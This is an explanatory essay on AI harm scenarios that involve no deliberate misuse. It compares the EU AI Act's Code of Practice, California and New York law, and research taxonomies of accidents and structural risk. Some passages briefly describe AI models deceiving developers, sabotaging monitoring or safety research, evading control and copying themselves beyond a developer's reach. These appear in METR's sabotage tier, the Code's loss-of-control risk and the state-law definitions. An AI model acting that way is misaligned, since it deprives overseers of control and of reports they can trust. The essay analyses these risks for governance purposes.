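# Harm scenarios for general-purpose AI beyond deliberate misuse

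## What a harm scenario is, and why most describe misuse

A harm scenario is a step-by-step description of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could lead to serious harm. Companies that build AI write harm scenarios to decide what to test before they release a system and which protections it needs. Regulators use them to check the companies' work. Most published scenarios involve a person who wants to do damage, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen or a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious code. AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended, but far fewer scenarios describe this.

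### The basic terms

General-purpose AI can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing computer code, making images and operating a computer. Narrow AI does one thing, such as playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. It is a review of the evidence, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. The report also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the program that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window or a content filter.

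An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human supervision. It can use tools to create files, act on websites or hand tasks to other agents. An agent may cause harm before anyone reviews its actions, whereas a person can read a chatbot's answer before using it.

A hypothetical example makes the remaining terms easier to understand. Suppose that many banks use AI agents, all running on the same model, to maintain their payment software. One night the agents install a faulty change, and in the morning card payments fail at several banks at once.

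The *hazard* is the potential source of harm. Here it is a set of agents with permission to change live payment software. The *event* is what happens to make the hazard cause harm. In this case, the faulty change goes live. The *harm* is the damage people then suffer, such as a shop losing a day's sales or a patient being unable to pay for medicine. A *safeguard* is anything meant to prevent or limit the harm. The banks might try each change on a copy of the software first, require an engineer's approval, or let the agents update only one bank at a time.

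In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) takes the definitions of hazard and event from international standards, but concedes that choosing which factor in a story to call the hazard is partly a matter of judgement. In the banking case, someone could reasonably choose the shared model instead of the permissions. Bengio and colleagues use "hazard" more broadly, for any event or activity that could cause harm, which blurs the line between hazard and event.

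### Risk as a list of scenarios

Specialists have had more trouble defining "risk." Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. The committee gave up after four years, and its final report advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them.

Kaplan's own choice went back to the society's first journal issue. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to analyse a risk is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One set of answers forms a triplet, which they wrote as ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩: a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

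R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Take a household that runs its washing machine at night while everyone is asleep. With made-up figures, the list might look like this.

| What can happen | How likely in a year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The hose works loose and water runs through the floor | 1 in 100 | €2,000 of repairs |
| The motor overheats and the kitchen burns | 1 in 10,000 | €200,000 of damage, perhaps a death |
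| Something not yet on the list | Needs an estimate | Unknown |

Many people would now multiply across each row. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* gives an often-used definition of risk as the probability of an undesired event times its consequences. On that definition, the flood and the fire are equal risks, since each comes to €20 a year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because multiplication makes a rare disaster look identical to a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. The household can pay for a new floor out of savings, but it may not recover from the fire at all.

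They kept the information by drawing a curve that shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. If we ignore the last row, the household has a 1.01% chance each year of losing €2,000 or more, and a 0.01% chance of losing €200,000 or more.

The last row is a response to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants. Critics said they would never trust the result, however careful the work, because no finite list of scenarios can cover everything that can go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that such lists are incomplete, so they added a category for everything nobody had thought of and asked what probability the evidence supports for it, as for any other row. They noted that the evidence always includes the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet, since anything that had would already have its own row.

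Kaplan later recommended starting with a scenario in which nothing goes wrong. In the household, the wash finishes and nobody wakes up. At the banks, the agents test a change, an engineer approves it and payments continue. This plan is worth writing down even though it seems obvious, because each harm scenario is a departure from it, and departures are hard to spot when nobody has stated the plan.

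Risk and hazard also differ on this view. Kaplan and Garrick used the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They expressed the relation as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, and concluded that more safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero. The equation leaves out that a safeguard against one hazard, such as a smoke alarm, may do nothing about another.

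### Threat modelling and risk modelling

In the washing-machine table, nobody wants to damage the house. A security adviser visiting the same family would write a different list, covering what burglars might want, what tools they carry and which window they would try. The adviser would also have to allow for burglars responding to precautions, since a new lock on the front door may send them round to the back. Tightening the clip on the washing machine's hose, by contrast, does not make its motor more likely to overheat.

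The adviser is doing *threat modelling*, which usually means working out paths to harm that start from an adversary who intends it. *Risk modelling* covers paths to harm of any origin. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe it as setting out the causal steps from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely the path is and how bad the result would be. They treat threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling. The triplet applies to all risk modelling, because the question "what can happen?" covers harm whether or not anybody intended it.

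Not everyone separates the two terms. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines threat modelling broadly enough to include ways a model could "otherwise cause harm", but they report that developers use it to anticipate misuse.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, uses the term "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling". In the glossary, the AI Office acknowledges that people often use the two interchangeably, and the only reason it gives for its choice is that "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin gives a stronger reason for the same choice, which is that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor and some AI risks have none. The Code does not make this argument, and its wording does not by itself settle how much harm without an attacker a company has to model.

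### Three categories, and two meanings of "systemic"

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about.

The first category is malicious use, or *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, fraudsters have cloned the voices of executives and relatives and persuaded their victims to transfer money.

*Malfunctions* are cases in which a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. For example, AI systems have invented legal precedents, which lawyers then cited in court documents. Bengio and colleagues also include loss-of-control scenarios, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

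*Systemic risks* arise from widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The plainest example is the effect on work. Using evidence available up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A young copywriter who cannot find a job because the software writes well is harmed even though nobody misused the software and it worked as intended.

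The categories overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the invented precedents were a malfunction, but they reached the court because a lawyer trusted a confidently worded answer without checking it. If a whole profession develops that habit, which researchers call automation bias, the problem also becomes one of widespread use.

EU law uses the word "systemic" differently. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model. The definition applies whether or not anyone intended the harm. The Code singles out four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological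 and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues would class a terrorist's use of a model to build a biological weapon as malicious use, while the AI Office would class it as a systemic risk. Job losses across an industry are systemic for Bengio and colleagues but are not among the Code's four systemic risks, though its longer list of examples for companies to consider includes economic security. One way to avoid this confusion is to keep "systemic risk" for the legal meaning and use "system-wide effect" for harm that comes from widespread reliance on AI.

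### Why the first scenarios were about attackers

Touzet and colleagues found that public examples of scenario building tend to stay within a single domain, such as cyberattacks or the creation of biological threats, and do not usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle serious risks from their most capable models. According to Bengio and colleagues, most of these frameworks also concentrate on a few areas, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Weapons and hacking nearly always involve an attacker, though autonomous behaviour need not.

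There were a few exceptions even then. The AI company Cohere included harm from ordinary use, such as a model that writes insecure code for a customer who wanted good code, and Nvidia's framework covered unlawful discrimination at scale.

Part of the reason is probably practical, since a scenario about an attack has an identifiable actor, and the rest of the story follows from what that actor wants and lacks. Chin's outline for CBRN risk has only three steps: a model has the relevant capabilities, someone releases a harmful agent, and many people are injured or die. Chin calls this pathway linear because each step leads to the next. Accidents in large connected systems often don't follow such a sequence. In Chin's example of a tightly optimised supply chain, a small disruption can set off feedback loops and cause far more damage than its size would suggest.

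Evaluators can also test for misuse. They can ask a model expert questions about pathogens, or have it look for weaknesses in software; in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. They can also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with, say, only the internet. Results like these affect decisions; in 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It is much less clear what laboratory test of a single model would have warned anyone about the banks.

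Touzet and colleagues caution against reading too much into such scores. A capability is a source of risk and one input to a risk model. The score does not measure how likely somebody is to use the capability or how much damage would follow, so on its own it leaves two of Kaplan and Garrick's questions unanswered.

AI companies could also borrow methods and vocabulary from computer security and biosecurity. Computer security specialists had long practised threat modelling, penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) and red-teaming, in which a group plays the adversary. Biosecurity had policies for keeping dangerous organisms away from people who might misuse them. None of this shows that the emphasis on misuse was a mistake, and some arguments for putting misuse first have nothing to do with convenience.

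A list that covered only attackers would omit both the bank failure and the invented precedents, and perhaps other scenarios too. These gaps are odd because neither belongs in the extra category that Kaplan and Garrick meant for scenarios nobody had thought of. Anyone who has been through a failed software update can imagine the bank failure, and lawyers have already filed invented precedents in court.

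## Setting the boundary: what laws and company policies count

Companies start with the risks that a law or their own policy obliges them to consider, and few write scenarios for every harm they can imagine. If the definition of a serious risk leaves out an unintended payment failure, probably nobody at the AI company will write that scenario, test for it or decide beforehand how much of the risk to accept. The EU has detailed rules on which risks to consider. California and New York have shorter laws that set different boundaries.

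### The AI Act's definition

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The market effect can come from the number of users the model reaches, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

*Recital 110*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists possible systemic risks that need no attacker, such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. Recitals explain the Act's purpose but create no duties of their own. This one includes "unintended issues of control" alongside intentional misuse, and lists a model's reliability among the factors that affect risk. It also mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, community or field of activity. A faulty change that stops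 card payments at several banks fits that description well.

The word "specific" is difficult to interpret because the definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, yet ordinary software updates were breaking payment systems long before such models existed. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) consider three readings of the word in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*.

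On the strictest reading, a whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models to count. That would exclude far too much, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. On the loosest reading, a risk counts if it comes from a capability the most advanced models have, even if many weaker models have it too. Writing text is such a capability, so the false statements and discrimination that can come with it would count.

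An intermediate reading compares levels of risk. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and on this reading a risk is specific if that combination is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for the rest. The risk of a model helping with a biological weapon qualifies if the newest models give a would-be attacker much more help than older ones. A high risk does not qualify if it is roughly equal in old and new models.

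Hacker and colleagues prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. The AI Office's guidelines assume that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. The Act also ties these capabilities to benchmark results and computing power, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

It is hard to say what this means for the banks. A more capable model presumably makes fewer faulty changes, which suggests the risk is not specific to advanced models. But the banks would never have let an older model work on live payment software, so the failure could only happen because the new model was good enough to be trusted with the job.

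Hacker and colleagues run into the same problem with hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. One study they cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the decline matters for the legal argument. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk looks less specific to them, but the total harm could still be greater if readers find the remaining errors more convincing and act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues think there is at best a narrow case for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk. By the same reasoning, the risk of accidents in general could fall outside the definition as models become more reliable, even while more people come to depend on them.

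### How the Code turns the definition into scenarios

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out what companies should do about systemic risks. The underlying legal duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the Act. According to the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025), OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI voiced support for the Code when it came out, while Meta said it would not sign.

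Under Measure 2.1 of the AI Office's Code, a company's list of systemic risks always includes the four that the Code calls "specified" risks. To find any others, the company starts from five broad types of risk, which match the five kinds of harm named in the Act's definition. The Code's examples of risks within these types include major accidents, damage to critical sectors, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power. The company then examines the nature and sources of each candidate risk to decide whether it is systemic.

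To judge the nature of a risk, the company looks at two sets of characteristics. The essential ones repeat the three conditions in the Act. The contributing ones are a longer list:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than safeguards can respond;
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse;
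- a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

The bank failure has at least three of the contributing characteristics: it gets worse as more banks use the model, it happens overnight, and a single faulty change causes all the damage. But these cannot replace the essential characteristics. A company that believes its newest model is safer with payment software than the last one could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and leave it off its list of risks. The company would still have to explain to the AI Office, in its report, how it identified risks, so there would at least be some record of the omission.

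Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk on the list and leaves their number and detail to the company. Measure 3.3 requires the company to model each risk with those scenarios, using methods that are at least state of the art. Neither measure mentions an attacker or requires a scenario without one, so whether a company examines harm without an attacker depends almost entirely on which risks remain on the list after Measure 2.1.

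Two of the four specified risks clearly cover more than attacks. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code lists misalignment with human intent, deception and self-replication among the possible causes, and any of these could occur without a malicious user.

The other is CBRN, since the entry covers "attacks or accidents". It would apply if a vaccine researcher asked a model how to handle a dangerous virus, followed a confident but wrong answer about containment, and unintentionally infected the neighbourhood. Readers can easily miss this because the text goes straight on to malicious actors and the weapons and materials they might obtain. The entries for cyber offence and harmful manipulation also concentrate on deliberate acts, although someone could read "strategic distortion" of beliefs to include a model that manipulates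 people without being asked.

A company may later have to reconsider a risk it left out. When drawing up its list, it must consider serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. A real payment outage or a letter from the AI Office might therefore do more to persuade a company to write the bank scenario than any argument about the word "specific".

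### What depends on the choice of scenarios

The scenarios a company chooses affect how hard its evaluators try to draw out a model's capabilities. A casual test can miss some of them, so evaluators may give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training, which the Code calls elicitation. Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must at least match the skill of the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. They must also match the way people are likely to use the model, including the tools it will have.

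If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, evaluators have to work as hard as that group would. The bank scenario has no such group, so only the requirement about expected use remains. Meeting it would mean testing the model with the permissions and software that the banks' agents have. The company has to do that if it plans or is considering such a use, or if it knows that similar models are already used this way and cannot rule out the same use for its own. Testing for the model's best performance also measures something slightly different from what the banks would want to know, which is how often the model gets routine work badly wrong on a normal night.

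Scenarios also help decide whether a company can skip some of its duties. Under Appendix 2.2, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk only if the company cannot reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not affect the risk, and there must be no other known difference or reason to believe that the risk has materially increased. If the model qualifies, the company does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company does not have to update its report every six months or publish a summary of it.

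Suppose a new model has the same benchmark scores as the old one but costs a tenth as much, and twenty banks adopt it where two had used the old one. A company that had already written a scenario about many banks relying on one model would notice the difference at once. A company without that scenario would have to catch it under the general wording about other reasons for concern. The reference model may not help much, since it may never have been examined for accidents. Any model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

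Companies must also decide how much risk to accept. Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. They must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may add other measures such as propensities (what the model tends to do) or risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. As CSET points out, companies choose how much risk is acceptable, but because they must set the criteria in advance, they cannot quietly loosen them just before a release.

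Capability tiers make sense for weapons, since a model that cannot explain how to make a nerve agent is of little use to someone trying to make one. They make less sense for the banks. A tier might be defined by the ability to update payment software without human help, and a model would reach it whether one bank used it or twenty. A limit on the share of a country's payment traffic that may depend on one model would fit the problem better, but testers cannot measure that share in a laboratory.

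The Code lets a company use other appropriate criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, unless it is one of the four specified risks. It gives no examples, so companies that want to set limits on system-wide effects have to devise their own criteria. Loss of control is a specified risk, so companies must use tiers that start from capability, even though the danger also depends on whether a model is inclined to resist being shut down.

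### A company policy under the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these rules into a policy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary company. METR cautions that the draft may not fully follow the Code and is not necessarily its ideal framework.

The draft copies the phrase "attacks or accidents" into its description of CBRN risk, but its tier leaves out accidents. The tier covers a model that gives non-experts expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. According to METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already taken precautions for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively, because those models might have reached the companies' own versions of this threshold.

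The tier determines the safeguards in the draft. The company would check customers' identities, watch for signs of weapons work and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The vaccine researcher would pass the identity check and has no interest in weapons. She needed a correct answer about containment, or a warning that the model had no reliable answer, and the tier does not measure whether the model provides either.

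Loss of control gets fuller treatment, with two tiers that need no malicious user:

- **AI research.** The model can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. METR's concern is that AI development could start to feed on itself and outrun the people overseeing it.
- **Sabotage.** The model could undermine safety-critical work inside the AI company, for example by disabling monitoring, corrupting safety research or making its successors misaligned in a way nobody notices.

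Some of the safeguards against sabotage would also limit mistakes. The draft would give agents only the permissions they need and require human oversight of high-stakes decisions, which is roughly what the banks should have done. An agent without permission to change live payment software cannot break it, either deliberately or by mistake. The draft would also have the developer work with customers who use such a model in critical infrastructure. But these protections would apply only once a model is capable of sabotage, and a model can break a payment system well before it is able to deceive its developer.

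The imaginary company always analyses the Code's four specified risks. It identifies others through a review that includes critical infrastructure and economic security, and selects among them partly by whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities. The company has thus turned the Act's word "specific" into a selection rule in its policy, with the same consequences for the bank scenario.

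### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly about "catastrophic risk", and they set the boundary by numbers of casualties and dollar amounts. Both laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, both also define large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

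In December 2025, New York's threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, while California's threshold for catastrophic risk was 50 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York amended its law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now use the same definition. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

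Under that definition, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be a crime such as murder, assault or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

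Only the weapons route requires a malicious person. An agent that empties savings accounts on its own could count, and so could one that escapes its developer's control. The states and the EU therefore broadly agree on loss of control, but they differ on ordinary errors. It is unclear what criminal intent would mean for software, but a botched update does not seem to be theft or a cyberattack. The banks' agents also did what their users had allowed, so they did not evade anyone's control.

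Applied to five hypothetical cases, the two approaches give quite different results.

| Case | The EU's Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccine researcher follows wrong advice and a virus escapes | Inside: CBRN accidents belong to a specified risk | Probably outside, since there was no weapon |
| An agent copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach, and disrupts hospitals | Inside: loss of control is a specified risk | Inside, if one incident is large enough |
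| A faulty change stops card payments at several banks | Depends on the meaning of "specific" | Outside |
| A medical assistant suggests slightly wrong doses, and 60 patients die in different hospitals over a year | Depends on the meaning of "specific" | Outside |
| Young copywriters cannot find work | Depends on the meaning of "specific"; economic security is among the Code's examples | Outside |

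The medical case tests the "single incident" wording. The sixty deaths exceed the threshold, but they happened in different places over twelve months. If one faulty update caused them all, a lawyer could argue that the update was a single incident, but that argument would be much weaker if the assistant made a different mistake each time. Harm that builds up slowly is hard to fit under this wording, however large the total.

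The money threshold also has gaps. A long payment outage might cost shops more than $1 billion in lost sales, but those probably do not count as damage to property. New York also excludes losses in the value of shares, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The copywriters lost the chance of a job, which involves no loss of life or property.

Still, the list of three routes excludes more non-misuse scenarios than the thresholds do. Even if New York lowered its thresholds to one death and one dollar and deleted the words "single incident", the medical assistant would remain outside the definition, because it did not help with a weapon, commit anything like a crime or evade control. According to Wiley, the definition also excludes harm from information that was already publicly available, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model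 did not materially contribute to the harm.

The incident-reporting rules cover somewhat more. According to the same encyclopedia article, New York developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, with no minimum number of victims. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and increases catastrophic risk. The deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

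Large developers in New York also have to assess risks from models they use only internally. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a duty to send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months or on another agreed schedule. Outsiders cannot easily misuse a model they have no access to, so these assessments probably have to focus more on what the model might do by itself.

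The AI Office's Code likewise has wider rules for incidents that have already happened. A company must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, even indirectly. The regulator would therefore learn of the medical assistant after the first death that the company connected to it, whether or not anyone had written a scenario. The shortest deadline, two days, applies to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. That deadline would not apply if the banks restored payments by the evening, but the company would still have to report any serious harm to property within fifteen days.

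### Is the European definition too narrow?

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. The idea comes from finance, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than one of its parts. A run on one bank becomes systemic when it spreads to others, so what matters is how the banks are connected, not how sophisticated the first one to fail was. Similarly, an unremarkable model that half an industry relies on may be more dangerous than an advanced one with few users.

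They support this with examples of harm that older or simpler systems have already caused. People have misused image models well behind the frontier to create fake nude pictures of real women, and outdated AI in banking has caused recurring failures that did not involve misuse.

They also describe a "moving target problem". Since the definition refers to the most advanced models, a model can drop out of it because a competitor releases a better one, even if the same banks still use the old model for the same work. In a longer draft of the paper, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) add that developers tend to shift their attention to newer models, so the old one may get fewer security fixes just as the legal duties for it end. They propose measuring "most advanced" against a fairly fixed level of capability, but acknowledge that the AI Office rejects a fixed level in its guidelines.

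Hacker and colleagues also complain that the four specified risks hardly mention fundamental rights. Large-scale discrimination can be included through the five broad types, but they doubt that companies or the AI Office will pay much attention to risks included this way. The draft describes considerable tension in the groups that worked on the Code. Large American technology companies and people worried about human extinction wanted to concentrate on extreme risks, while others wanted equal attention for harms already affecting people.

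The case for a narrower definition is largely practical. In a statement on the day of publication, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter said they had written it for about 5 to 15 companies. They worried that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Otherwise, rules meant for a few very large developers could apply to many firms with much less dangerous products.

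Hacker and colleagues concede part of this in their draft. Almost every general-purpose model can leak personal information or make false claims about someone. If that were enough for a systemic risk, nearly all of them would qualify and the label would no longer distinguish between models. Other scholars have complained that the concept is already too broad because it mixes technical failures, social problems and uncertainty in a way that nobody can measure.

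A broader list of risks also takes more work. A company with fifty risks on its list might handle all of them badly, because each one requires scenarios, risk modelling, evaluations and acceptance criteria. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

Hacker and colleagues have a good answer to the worry about small companies. They would define systemic risk broadly and decide separately which models carry the legal duties, based on computing power, capability or company size. A legislator could then exempt a small developer without treating its model as harmless. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple their technology is. A comparable measure for AI might be the number of banks or hospitals that depend on a model.

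Their answer does less to address the length of the list. A large developer would still face every risk that fits the broader definition, and it might reasonably reply that the banks know their own payment systems better and should write that scenario themselves. This reply has some merit, since the Code's chapter covers model developers and leaves the products built on their models to other rules. But each bank sees only its own software. The developer is far more likely to know that twenty banks have given the same model the same job, and the Code already treats the number of business users as a possible source of systemic risk. That seems a good reason to keep the bank failure on the developer's list, though it doesn't help the developer choose which of the many other possible failures to include.

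## Sorting failure modes and deciding which to include

An AI developer could list hundreds of failures that involve no attacker. Sorting them into kinds makes gaps in the list easier to notice, and failures of the same kind often need similar safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to sort them, and a failure that is obvious under one scheme may not fit any category in another.

### Sorting by who or what is at fault

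For a long time, the usual division was between misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unintended. Earlier steps may offer better chances to prevent the harm.

One example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit, and better vision software would not have removed that pressure.

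Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural causes of harm by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If a criminal gives up, the risk of misuse falls, and if an engineer takes more care, the risk of an accident falls. When the cause is structural, the risk stays about the same because other people are under the same pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

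A structural harm can occur even without a malfunction. For example, if AI makes a country's missiles and submarines much easier to track, that country may fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate first in a crisis, even though no AI system takes part in the fighting.

In the bank example, the faulty change is an accident. The structural part is that many banks gave the same job to the same model, perhaps because each saved money and none had a reason to check what the others were using. A bank that switched models would protect its own customers but leave the country's payments almost as exposed as before.

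Google DeepMind's researchers divide risks into four areas. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe is one of the authors, and the structural category is still there:

- **Misuse.** The user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
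- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** The harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it.

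The main addition is to split accidents by what the system knows, which is useful because the remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes but will also be harder to supervise. However, the split is difficult to apply. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include an "instinctive" bias and a model whose training has made it sincerely believe that a harmful action is good. An engineer looking at the banks' broken software could not tell from the damage alone whether the agents had been mistaken or misaligned.

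Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They also recommend making the model more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, separately checking that its actions are safe, and releasing it in stages.

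DeepMind concedes that severe harm from mistakes is rare partly because it sets such a high bar for "severe", counting only incidents that significantly harm humanity. Its argument is much weaker for a national payment outage, since testing has not stopped ordinary software updates from breaking payment systems. A company with a lower bar therefore can't simply copy DeepMind's decision to leave mistakes out.

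The stated reason for excluding structural risks is instead that each one often needs its own approach and may require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create. This explains why a technical paper would leave these risks to others, but it does not make them less likely or less serious.

Other schemes classify accidents differently. *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) groups them with discrimination and misinformation under "unreliability". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) has three main categories (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) and treats accidents as one of several "amplifiers" that make all three worse. A company checklist based on those three categories might have no row for a medical assistant that sometimes gets a dose wrong.

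### Sorting by how the harm came about

Researchers can also start from harm that has already happened. Hoffmann (2025) did this for CSET in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, using the AI Incident Database, a collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. She identified six mechanisms of harm by studying over 200 incidents in detail, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as making fake nude pictures of real people. In misuse, only the user intends harm. In an attack on an AI system, an outsider makes the system behave harmfully.

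The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures.** The system makes an error, breaks down or produces biased results. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for people with disabilities handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly. The calculation was incorrect for more than 19% of recipients.
- **Failures of human oversight.** People are supposed to catch the system's errors but do not. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for immigrants to the UK as suspicious. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of these tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas.
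- **Integration harm.** The system works as intended but does damage in the place where people use it. After Chicago's police adopted a system that detects gunshots, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911.

These cases need different remedies. Correct software would have helped the care recipients in Arkansas, but even an accurate gunshot detector can draw officers away from other emergencies. Someone who sorted only by fault might put all three under "accident" and recommend more testing for each.

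Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. For another 48, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. She concludes that most incidents are unintentional.

This is good evidence that unintended harm is common, but weaker evidence about how often each kind occurs. The database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. It also poorly captures harm that has no specific date, such as students gradually learning less because they rely on AI. Hoffmann assumed harm was unintentional unless she had evidence that the developer intended it, which may raise the count of unintentional harms. Many of the incidents involve systems built for a single purpose, so the proportions may differ for general-purpose AI.

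### Describing one risk in several ways

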